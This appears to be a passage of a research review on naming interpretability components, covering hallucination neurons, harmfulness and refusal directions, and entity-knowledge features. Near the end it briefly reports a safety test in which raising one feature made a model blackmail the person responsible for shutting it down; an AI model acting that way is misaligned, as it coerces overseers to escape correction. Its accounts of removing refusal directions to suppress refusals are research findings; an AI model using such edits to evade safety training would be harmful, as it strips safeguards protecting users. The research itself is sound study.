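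The examples used to find the neurons don't help distinguish over-compliance from hallucination either. The model gave an answer in all 2,000 of them, so its compliance with the request never varied. Gao and colleagues would say that it over-complied whenever it should have admitted ignorance, but in their data that happened exactly when the answer was false, so the two labels are identical, as the true answer and the requested answer are in Jayabahu's conversations with allies.

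One rival explanation is that the neurons reflect a tendency to answer at all, whatever the user wants. This would explain why the model accepts false premises and gives harmful help. It explains less well why the model drops a correct answer, since the model is answering whether it keeps that answer or changes it.

Another possibility is that H-neurons affect confidence. Gao and colleagues found that amplifying them made a model more likely to abandon its answers when a user objected, which fits neurons that lower confidence better than neurons that raise it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the final layer that change how sure a model is of its next word but rarely change which word it ranks first. Lowering confidence made the model's predictions worse where it was right and better where it was wrong. H-neurons could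 be tested for the same pattern on ordinary text, where there is no user to comply with.

These names make different predictions about what amplifying the neurons should do:

| Situation | Over-compliance | Tendency to answer | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks an unanswerable question | More invented answers | More invented answers | More hedging |
| The same, but the user adds "Tell me if you don't know" | More admissions | Fewer admissions | More admissions |
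| The user objects to a correct answer | Gives in more | Little change | Gives in more |
| The model continues a news article | Little change | Little change | Less certain of each word |

The test in the second row is probably the most useful, because complying with the user and being truthful require the same behavior. If amplifying the neurons made a model invent answers even after the user had asked it not to, "over-compliance" would be a poor name. Nobody seems to have run this test on H-neurons.

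### Switching the neurons off

The replications asked a simpler question: does changing H-neurons change how often a model is wrong?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found sets of such neurons in five models and six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. Classifiers had an average AUC of 0.783 within a subject, but only 0.563 on other subjects. In three of the models, they then switched the neurons off and asked 200 new questions per subject. The share of wrong answers rose by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about 2 answers in 1,000, though it should have fallen if the name were right. Tripling the activations lowered it by 0.0006. Random neurons had practically no effect.

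They conclude that H-neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it. That fits the results, but they used "hallucination" more broadly than Gao and colleagues did, counting any wrong answer, including a wrong judgment about whether a sentence of financial news is positive. Five of the six subjects used multiple-choice or classification questions, where a model always has an answer to pick and can hardly decline. If H-neurons affect whether a model answers, these questions were unlikely to reveal it.

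In classification tasks, a label preference can also be mistaken for hallucination. Suppose a model calls too many actions morally acceptable. Most of its mistakes will then be "acceptable", and a neuron that tracks this label will predict mistakes. On a test where the model uses a similar label too rarely, the same neuron will predict correct answers. That could explain some of the stranger results, such as a classifier trained on code that ranked one model's moral judgments backward, with an AUC of 0.210. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that code and moral judgment have opposing hallucination signals. But the result is based on only 66 answers, and checking for label preference would take little work.

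Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did find an effect. They used open-ended questions and two related models, with 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| H-neurons off | 0.472 | 0.477 |
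| H-neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount in both models. This is surprising, because removing neurons that cause hallucination should reduce false answers.

Cavus and colleagues say the effect goes beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compares changing the H-neurons with changing nothing, not with changing random neurons. In Gemma, random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points, and the remaining point is 5 questions out of 500. In MedGemma, changing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as changing the H-neurons lowered it. So the evidence for an effect specific to H-neurons is weak in Gemma and weaker in MedGemma.

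### Could refusals explain the drop?

Cavus and colleagues counted any explicit refusal as incorrect. If the same rule applied during the intervention, accuracy could fall while hallucination also fell. Here is how that might look in Gemma, with invented numbers for the second and third rows:

| Out of 500 answers | No change | H-neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 248 | 236 |
| False | 242 | 194 |
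| Declined | 10 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 0.496 to 0.472, as in the study. Yet the model gives a fifth fewer false answers, because it declines 48 questions that it would have got wrong and 12 that it would have got right. We would expect this if the neurons make the model answer when it should decline. But accuracy would fall by the same amount if the model never declined and got 12 more questions wrong.

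So refusals could explain the direction, but the reported figures don't show whether they do. The result for doubled neurons counts slightly against that explanation. Refusals already counted as wrong, so accuracy couldn't fall if doubling only turned refusals into guesses, yet it fell by 0.6 points in Gemma and 1.9 in MedGemma.

H-neurons might also contribute more when the model answers wrongly because it is working harder on difficult questions, not because they cause the errors. Since CETT ignores direction, some might even push against the false answer. Or the intervention might do general damage, which Cavus and colleagues say they can't rule out because they didn't test other abilities. Reporting correct, false and declined answers separately would be a first step toward telling these explanations apart.

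In their replication, Cavus and colleagues labeled a question "hallucinated" if none of ten responses contained the right answer, so a question that the model answered with "I don't know" ten times would get that label. Gao and colleagues had excluded such cases. Some of the neurons found in the replication may therefore predict that a model will decline to answer, which is nearly the opposite of hallucinating.

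### Interchangeable neurons

Even if H-neurons did cause false answers, other neurons might cause them too, and an L1 penalty is a poor tool for finding out. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same penalty. If the neurons differ slightly, the classifier will tend to put all the weight on whichever fits the sample a little better, and that could be the other neuron in another sample. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4, 2 and 4 for these three options, so minimizing it splits the weight equally.

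Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for this and related problems. Several use the Jaccard similarity of two sets of neurons, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten neurons that share six have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 in size | 19 of 22 have one |
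| Repeating the selection on resampled data | Average similarity below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Ranking neurons with an L2 penalty instead | Less than half the set is also at the top of the new ranking | 0% to 25% |
| Intervening on random neurons from the same layers | They have a similar effect | 0.482, against 0.472 for H-neurons |
| Repeating the selection on other datasets and models | Almost no shared neurons | 4, 1 and 0 shared between pairs of datasets |

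The last row includes some evidence in favor of H-neurons. Out of 348,160 neurons, the TriviaQA set contained ten and the biomedical set contained eight. They shared four, when sharing even one by chance would be very unlikely. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma. But no neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. The classifiers transferred between datasets much better than the neurons did. One trained on a set of web questions had an AUC of 0.809 on the biomedical questions, although it shared no neurons with the biomedical set.

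The 19 close substitutes are not duplicates, since a correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for about half of the variation in another. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many ordinary neurons have such a partner. If most do, the result describes Gemma's neurons in general. The researchers leave the obvious experiment, intervening on the substitutes and comparing the effects, for future work.

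Still, the diagnostics make it hard to call the selected neurons *the* hallucination neurons, because the classifier returns only a sample from a larger group. That sample may predict hallucination well, but this doesn't show that it alone determines whether the model hallucinates. If "hallucination" fits anything here, it fits the whole group or some direction that the group shares.

If similar neurons can take over when someone switches off nine of them, the small effects in both replications are evidence that those nine are unnecessary, but not evidence against a larger mechanism that includes them.

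### How many random neurons would do?

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used medical questions to test the idea that a larger group of neurons is involved. In four models, probes predicted wrong answers with AUCs from 0.767 to 0.863. Probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well, at 0.763 to 0.859. Selecting neurons helped mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the advantage was gone by 300. This helps explain why selection gave a clear advantage in *H-Neurons* for small sets like Llama's nine. It fits less well with Mistral-7B, where about 160 selected neurons still beat random ones by 17 points.

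However, the probes' task may have been easier than it appears, because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA-7B, for example, got about 75% of medical licensing questions wrong but only 7% of the questions in a set with automatically generated labels. For this model, ranking questions only by their dataset's error rate would give an AUC of about 0.76, and the probe got 0.767. Within single datasets, its probes ranged from 0.586 to 0.778. So PMC-LLaMA's "hallucination signal" may largely reflect the type of question, and it would not be surprising if any few hundred neurons contained that information. For Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by dataset gives only about 0.67, well below the probe's 0.863, so that probe must have learned something more.

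The signal was also present before the models answered. Probes on the prompt alone had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.84, which suggests that they detect something about the question, or about what the model knows, rather than the act of making something up. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that their classifiers still worked on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They see this as evidence that over-compliance begins early in training. An "unfamiliar question" signal would explain it at least as well, and base models have had less reason to learn to please users.

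Intervening on selected neurons changed the medical models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, just includes zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons over the random ones, though Vankadaru and colleagues note that some combinations had too few wrong answers for a fair test.

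### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things:

| Study | Neurons predict errors? | What the intervention measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Four compliance rates | Rise with amplification, no random control |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Yes, within a subject | Wrong answers, mostly multiple choice | +0.0019 when off |
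| Vankadaru and colleagues | Yes, partly through the dataset | Output on medical questions | 0.012, against 0.008 for random neurons |
| Cavus and colleagues | Yes | Correct answers, with refusals as errors | −0.024 when off, −0.014 for random neurons |

Some of the remaining differences come from how each group selected neurons. Gao and colleagues found about 35 in Gemma-3-4B, and Cavus and colleagues found nine. Vaddi and Vaddi left out the division by the length of the layer's output, so their version of CETT favors neurons in layers with large outputs. Neither replication chose λ the way Gao and colleagues did. With Gao and colleagues' choice, switching the neurons off should have little effect on trivia, so a tiny change in factual accuracy doesn't contradict their paper.

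The intervention results count against the name "hallucination neurons" if it means that the neurons affect hallucination. None of the interventions on factual questions showed that switching the neurons off makes a model more accurate, and only a count of refusals could support the claim that it makes a model hallucinate less. The name is fine as shorthand for neurons that predict errors on questions like those used to find them, although "error-predicting neurons" would be less likely to mislead.

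"Over-compliance" could still be right, since none of the three later groups repeated the tests it came from. A convincing test would use Gao and colleagues' own models and neurons, and amplify random neurons and close substitutes by the same factor. It would also include prompts where the compliant response is to say "I don't know".

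## Separating a behavior from what triggers it: refusal

Nobody seems to have run the experiments that would separate the rival names for hallucination neurons. Researchers have got further with refusal. A chat model may decline a request because it judges the request harmful or because it doesn't have the answer, and in both cases something has to turn that judgment into "Sorry, I can't help with that":

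harmful request or unknown subject → decision to decline → words of refusal

A component at any point in this chain can change how often the model refuses, so the refusal rate alone doesn't tell us where the component belongs. Suppose someone raises a component and the model refuses more often. Other prompts could then distinguish three possibilities:

| Prompt | It carries the judgment of harm | It carries the decision to decline | It carries "I don't know this" |
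|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I make a cake?" | Refuses, citing safety | Refuses | Answers, or pleads ignorance |
| "Could a cake recipe cause harm?" | Yes | Declines to answer | No |
| "Where was LeBron James born?" | Refuses, citing safety or privacy | Refuses | Pleads ignorance |

The second row is the best test for separating the judgment of harm from the decision to decline, because the model is asked directly whether something is harmful.

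### Harmful requests that the model accepts

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) writes that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction mediates whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that other researchers often assumed this direction also represents harmfulness and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

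It is an easy assumption to make. A well-trained model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so "harmful" and "refused" label the same examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected the model's mistakes: harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. For each activation h, they measured which of the two ordinary groups it resembled more:

score = cosine(h, refused harmful requests) − cosine(h, accepted harmless requests)

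A positive score means the activation is closer to those of refused harmful requests. A harmful request that the model accepts should get a positive score if the score follows harmfulness, and a negative score if it follows refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that the mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction. The chat template then adds a few tokens before the model's reply, and at the last of these the mistakes grouped by what the model went on to do. Of the neighboring positions they checked, the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

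They also raise an objection to their own reading of the second result. The model may accept some harmful requests because it misjudges them as harmless. The activations at the end of the prompt could then still reflect how harmful the model judges the request to be, and the grouping would look the same. Only an intervention can tell these explanations apart.

### Asking about harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. Someone who measured only refusals could therefore have given both directions the same name.

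To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues put each request inside a question. The model had to say whether the request could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request in the question | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
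| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

In the last cell, pushing the model toward refusal made it deny that a request to make a bomb could cause harm. We would expect the opposite from a direction that represents the judgment of harm.

Adding the harmfulness direction also makes models refuse ordinary harmless requests. A simpler explanation, that the direction just favors the word "Certainly", is unlikely to account for this. The two results together are much better evidence for the name than either alone.

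The test gives less support to the name "refusal direction." A model that answers "No" has answered the question, wrongly in the case of the bomb, rather than declined it. Zhao and colleagues accordingly say the direction triggers words that mean refusal, and they call the signal shallow. One could learn more by having the model answer A or B, since neither letter suggests refusal. If the direction made the model decline to choose, it would carry something closer to a decision. If the model chose normally, "direction that favors refusal words" would be a better description.

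The distinction also matters for building a monitor. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify requests, including harmful ones the model had failed to refuse. On requests that used persuasion, their classifier for Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The refusal signal was generally low on harmful requests the model didn't refuse, so a monitor based on it would tend to miss them.

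The term "the harmfulness direction" may be too simple, since Zhao and colleagues found that the direction could vary from one category of harm to another. Refusal directions were more consistent, which is plausible if many different judgments lead to the same few phrases of refusal.

### What a cosine of 0.16 shows

*HARC* (2026) later reported a similar separation in five model families. Reblitz-Richardson studied four models from different developers and extended Zhao and colleagues' result to GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons at length before it answers. At the end of the instruction, harmful and harmless requests differed by about five standard deviations along the harmfulness direction. The cosine between that direction and the later refusal direction was 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees.

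The cosine of 0.16 is for GPT-OSS only, and it depends on the position in the text from which the directions are taken. When Reblitz-Richardson took both from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, because the examples used to compute them overlapped heavily. Within the model's written reasoning it was 0.49. Quoting a cosine without its position could make harm and refusal look nearly identical or nearly unrelated in the same model.

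Harmfulness can still influence refusal when the cosine between their directions is low. Later layers could turn a representation of harmfulness into a refusal in a quite different direction.

Reblitz-Richardson tested this influence in OLMo-3-7B with closely matched requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with managing them honestly. The experiment swapped activations between the two requests and measured how far the model moved along its refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgment. It then repeated the swap using only selected directions, and computed what share of the full effect remained:

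| Directions swapped | Share of effect on refusal | Share of effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 moral directions | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 moral directions | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping the harm direction alone kept 0.33 of the effect on refusal, and about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside all 16 moral directions. Adding more moral content therefore did not increase the effect on refusal, although it kept increasing the effect on moral judgment.

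In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the broader moral directions kept 0.85 of the effect on refusal, about as much as on judgment (0.79), while harm alone kept 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. So "refusal direction" can refer to components with rather different inputs in different models.

The contrast within OLMo is less certain than the paper's title suggests. With 42 refusal pairs, the restricted swap's effects on judgment and refusal differed by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to establish whether the effects differ, and relies instead on the fact that the refusal figures level off, as they also did in the original 23 pairs.

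### A result that disappeared

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the test in which the model judges whether a request is harmful. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The Llama result did not hold in a stricter version of the experiment, which matched the size of the push and compared it with random directions. The harm direction flipped no answers and shifted them slightly toward "safe", the opposite of what its name suggests. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. In Llama, a name like "harm direction" can still mean that the direction predicts harmfulness, but this experiment no longer supports the claim that it changes the model's judgment.

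A comparison with random directions also narrowed another claim in the same paper. Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS's reasoning with an argument about whether a request was acceptable. Arguments against harmless requests produced refusals in all seven cases, and arguments in favor of harmful ones reversed six refusals out of ten. As the arguments for complying got stronger, the activations also moved about one standard deviation along the refusal direction. But about one in five of 500 random directions, chosen to match how the activations normally vary, showed at least as large a movement. The movement is therefore not evidence that the refusal direction carries the changing decision, though the changes in behavior still stand for this small sample.

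### Features named for what the model knows

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs, some of which Gemma 2 knew little about. They found features that strongly affect whether the model answers or declines, and named them known-entity and unknown-entity features. They could also have called them refusal features or, since one of them made the model invent facts, hallucination features.

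The name reflects how they found them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, leaving out the cases in between. Each feature then received a score:

separation = share of unknown entities where it is active − share of known entities where it is active

In an invented example, a feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. For known-entity features, the subtraction goes the other way. Ferrando and colleagues computed the score for each of the four entity types and ranked features by their lowest score, so a feature that worked only for athletes could not rank first. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. One of the resulting unknown-entity features was active on "Michael Joordan", while its known-entity counterpart was active on "Michael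 Jordan".

They ran this search on the base model, before any training as a chat assistant, and then steered the chat model. Raising the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering could also make it respond that it didn't know where LeBron James was born. Raising the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model gave a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. Ten random features at the same layer and strength served as controls. The pushes were large, about twice the length of the activation. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

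The features' effect on recall favors the other name over "refusal feature", though all of the evidence above fits both. In Gemma, certain attention heads retrieve facts about an entity from the tokens of its name. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for famous entities, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. A component that only produced words of refusal would not need to change this attention.

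Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure it knew an entity. The features shifted the answers in the expected directions, though the known-entity feature did so only slightly. This is weaker evidence, because a feature that just made "no" more likely would also produce the shift expected of the unknown-entity feature. Asking whether the entity was unfamiliar would reverse the expected answers and help rule that out.

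"Known" may still be slightly too strong. Entities whose facts a model recalls tend to be famous, with names that are common in the training text, so the features may track how familiar a name is. A name can be common in that text even when the model can't recall the birth date it has been asked for. But "familiar-name feature" and "known-entity feature" describe the same step in the chain, and both are more informative than a name based on refusals.

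Comparing a chat model with its base model is another way to tell a trigger from a decision. Models learn most of their refusals during chat training, but Ferrando and colleagues' features existed before it. Similarly, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, reports that harm directions taken from late in a model's initial training had modest effects on the chat version. But OLMo's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. Chat training seems to have connected existing signals to a largely new decision.

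Other researchers name directions of this kind after the behavior. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also examined questions about unknown entities and wrote about directions associated with confabulation (invented facts). That name describes what can go wrong, but a reader can't infer from it that the same kind of direction might make the model decline more often.

### A replication that raised the number of wrong answers

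If a feature tracks what a model knows, researchers should be able to use it to improve calibration, so that the model answers when it knows and declines when it doesn't. Vicentino tried this in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) with Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model roughly ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The predictive part of Ferrando and colleagues' result replicated. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814, and the signal again peaked in the middle layers. The feature was no better at detection than two much simpler methods, an ordinary probe (0.887) and a difference of means (0.859), though the sample was too small to resolve the differences.

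Steering with that feature had no effect on calibration. Removing the top 200 features together changed calibration by 4 to 8 standard deviations more than removing random sets of the same size did. Many papers would have reported a calibration mechanism without further tests.

Vicentino then had a judge model check whether the answers were right. For known entities, the results were:

| | Before | After removing 200 features |
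|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The correct answers disappeared and the model gave more wrong ones, whereas better calibration should have preserved the correct answers or added to them. Vicentino concluded that the intervention induces hallucination, and that beating a random control is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about calibration.

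The paper's name for what it found, "hallucination-induction circuit", may also be misleading. Removing 200 features that carry information about entities might damage the model's recall, making it get more questions wrong without any mechanism for making things up. If the model answers only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly before the removal, "known" doesn't describe them very well in this test, and there was little accuracy to lose.

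### Keeping the name "refusal direction"

Researchers can still use the name "refusal direction" to mean a direction that changes whether the model refuses, without any claim about why. "Brake pedal" also describes a causal role. The pedal slows the car whether the driver has seen a child or a red light, and nobody treats its position as a measure of what is in the road.

The evidence for that role is good. Such directions work across categories of harm and in several families of models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found that they have distinct directions, with safety refusals grouped apart from those about the limits of a model's abilities. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals, and the choice of direction affected the style of the refusal more than its frequency.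 The distinct directions are a reason to avoid saying "*the* refusal direction", but their similar effects support the idea of a shared control. "Harmfulness direction" would be a worse name, since Zhao and colleagues' test shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions can have opposite effects.

The refusal direction's name is not a reason to use it to detect harmful requests. When a model is about to comply with a harmful request, we should expect a low value on the direction. A high value does not necessarily mean that the model has judged the request harmful, because it may be refusing a harmless request by mistake.

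Removing the refusal direction can also affect behavior other than refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from Llama, accuracy on moral judgments fell from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo had no such effect.

Even the causal role depends on the intervention. In OLMo, removing the direction thoroughly eliminated refusals on one set of requests, 25% of which the model had refused before. But removing it at a single layer, with a different set of 100 harmful requests, raised the number of refusals from 62 to 78. The model complied with 17 requests it had previously refused and refused 33 it had previously accepted, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions. The direction matters to refusal in this model, but you can't predict from its name alone whether an intervention will raise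 or lower the refusal rate.

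## Wording the name and reporting the evidence

Few readers will guess that the names "refusal direction" and "hallucination neurons" are based on different kinds of evidence. Authors can help by deciding whether the component "predicts", "changes" or "represents" the behavior before they choose a name.

### From evidence to wording

The table uses an invented example. A researcher has found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B using a test in which the model can lie about its sales figures.

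| What the tests show | Wording they permit | Sample name | When to narrow or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts a score | "Activations along this direction predict false sales claims in Llama-3.1-8B" | Sales-lie predictor | Withdraw "lie" if the prediction fails once answer length and layout are matched |
| It changes a score in one model and dataset, and random directions don't | "Subtracting this direction halves the lying score on the sales test in Llama-3.1-8B" | Sales-test direction | Withdraw if the effect disappears on new sales questions |
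| It changes the behavior on several tests that played no part in finding it, with output bias, length and format excluded | "Subtracting this direction makes Llama-3.1-8B lie less" | Lying-control direction | Narrow if some kinds of lie don't respond. Withdraw "lying" if a shortcut explains the effect |
| It also tracks deception when nobody is steering, stays inactive for what the definition excludes, and the model uses it | "Llama-3.1-8B uses this direction to represent that it is deceiving someone" | Deception direction | Go back to "lying-control" if the direction is inactive during ordinary lies, or removing it prevents none of them |

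In Luikham's study of deception, the directions that worked best for steering lying were poor predictors of it, so a good result in one row doesn't justify the wording in the row above.

When an effect is real but occurs only under certain conditions, the name should be narrowed to include them, such as a particular model or kind of question. If a more mundane property accounts for the whole result, as answer letters mostly did in Gao and colleagues' NormBank test, the behavioral word should be removed from the name.

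A failed replication needs a large enough sample to justify either step. Suppose the direction originally cut lying from 40% of answers to 20%, and a second team, with 50 prompts per condition, sees a fall from 40% to 32%. The 95% interval for that fall runs from about −11 to 27 points, which is consistent with both the original 20-point effect and no effect. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points. The author could then keep the name but would have to report a smaller effect.

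### Similar activations, different effects

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary findings, gives a simple example of a label that fits what activates a feature but not what the feature does. A model asked for the color of grass answered "Green". Two of the features active on the prompt responded to the word "green" in similar contexts, and both directly favored green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

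The two features influenced different later features. The one that mattered fed into features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature this time changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label "green feature" fits both features but doesn't distinguish them. With the labels "green color-name feature" and "green hex-code feature", a reader would have known which one to suppress.

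Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means the feature with the effect always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
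| The same, plus output words it favors | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

So the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. The researchers chose groups of features with similar descriptions, which makes the task harder than checking the label of a random feature. Still, someone investigating a particular behavior will often have to choose between similarly described features. In one safety test, a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Several features related to desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when raised. Judging by their connections, the others concerned talking about desperation rather than acting on it.

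### Easy to describe, hard to steer with

If activation labels were a good guide to effects, SAEs whose features are easy to describe should also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied backtracking features, tested this with 90 SAEs on three models in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had a judge rate the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the ratings so that a zero on any of them made the total zero.

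They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Without ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

so 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and 0 means that agreement and disagreement are equally common. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Of the 4,005 pairs, about 65% agreed and 35% disagreed, which makes interpretability a slightly useful guide to steering.

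The relationship was strongest (0.54) among the SAEs that used the fewest features per token, about 50. Among those that used about 520, it was −0.22, though that estimate is uncertain and compatible with zero. Wang and colleagues also selected features that strongly changed the model's next-word probabilities when amplified. This improved steering by about half compared with the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. Some of that fall may occur because comparing SAEs by their strongest features probably reduces the differences in steering between them, leaving less variation for interpretability to predict.

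The study compares whole SAEs rather than individual labels. Each SAE contributed one interpretability score and one steering score, so we can't infer from the 0.298 whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE. The steering score also combines the accuracy of a label with the damage steering does to the text. A feature could produce exactly what its label describes and still score zero because the text is garbled.

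Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came closer to testing the labels themselves. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B whose activity matched a tag. A good match needed high precision (most posts that activate the feature have the tag) and high recall (most posts with the tag activate the feature).

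Precision and recall help in wording a name even without any steering. Suppose a feature is active on nearly all posts about baseball, but also on many about tennis and football. As a detector of baseball, it has high recall but low precision, so "sports" would be a better name. If a feature is active almost only on baseball posts but misses most of them, it may respond to something narrower, such as umpires or batting averages.

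When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with the features that best matched their labels, the features were "surprisingly causal" of those labels. Several forums produced features that steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting the model still worked better overall, but its lead was much smaller on the rating for including the concept, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered out features with little influence on the output, but leaving out that filter made only a modest difference. A close match between a feature's label and its activations was therefore good evidence about the feature's effects.

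That doesn't contradict the weak correlation across 90 SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 feature–tag pairs per forum, from SAEs with about 131,000 features, and adjusted some settings to improve the concept ratings. They left one layer and four forums out of that tuning, which guards against overfitting, but the finding still concerns the best-matched features, not typical ones. Their labels are also topics. "Baseball" is a good name for a feature that makes a model write about baseball, but a feature that makes it write about lying may have no effect on whether it lies. So for behavioral names, the study is a reason to choose features carefully and test them, but it can't replace the test.

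### Labels written by language models

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that such names can sound plausible even when the evidence is weak. They have one model propose a name and another referee it, then check whether the examples support the name. In a separate experiment, they remove the components that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing random ones. Keeping the two checks separate is sensible, as the two "green" features show.

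Newer tools describe activations in free text instead of using a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Claude model together. One learns to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages informative explanations but doesn't directly require them to be true.

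Many of the details in the explanations are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation and found that it stayed about as common throughout training, even as the explanations became more informative in other ways. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading explanations for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

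These rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. No comparable check exists for a claim such as "the model suspects a test", and we don't know whether themes are as reliable for claims of that kind.

An intervention can provide evidence for an explanation. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Explanations of the model's activations mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edited words didn't include the answer, so this is fairly good evidence that the explanations described something that influenced the choice.

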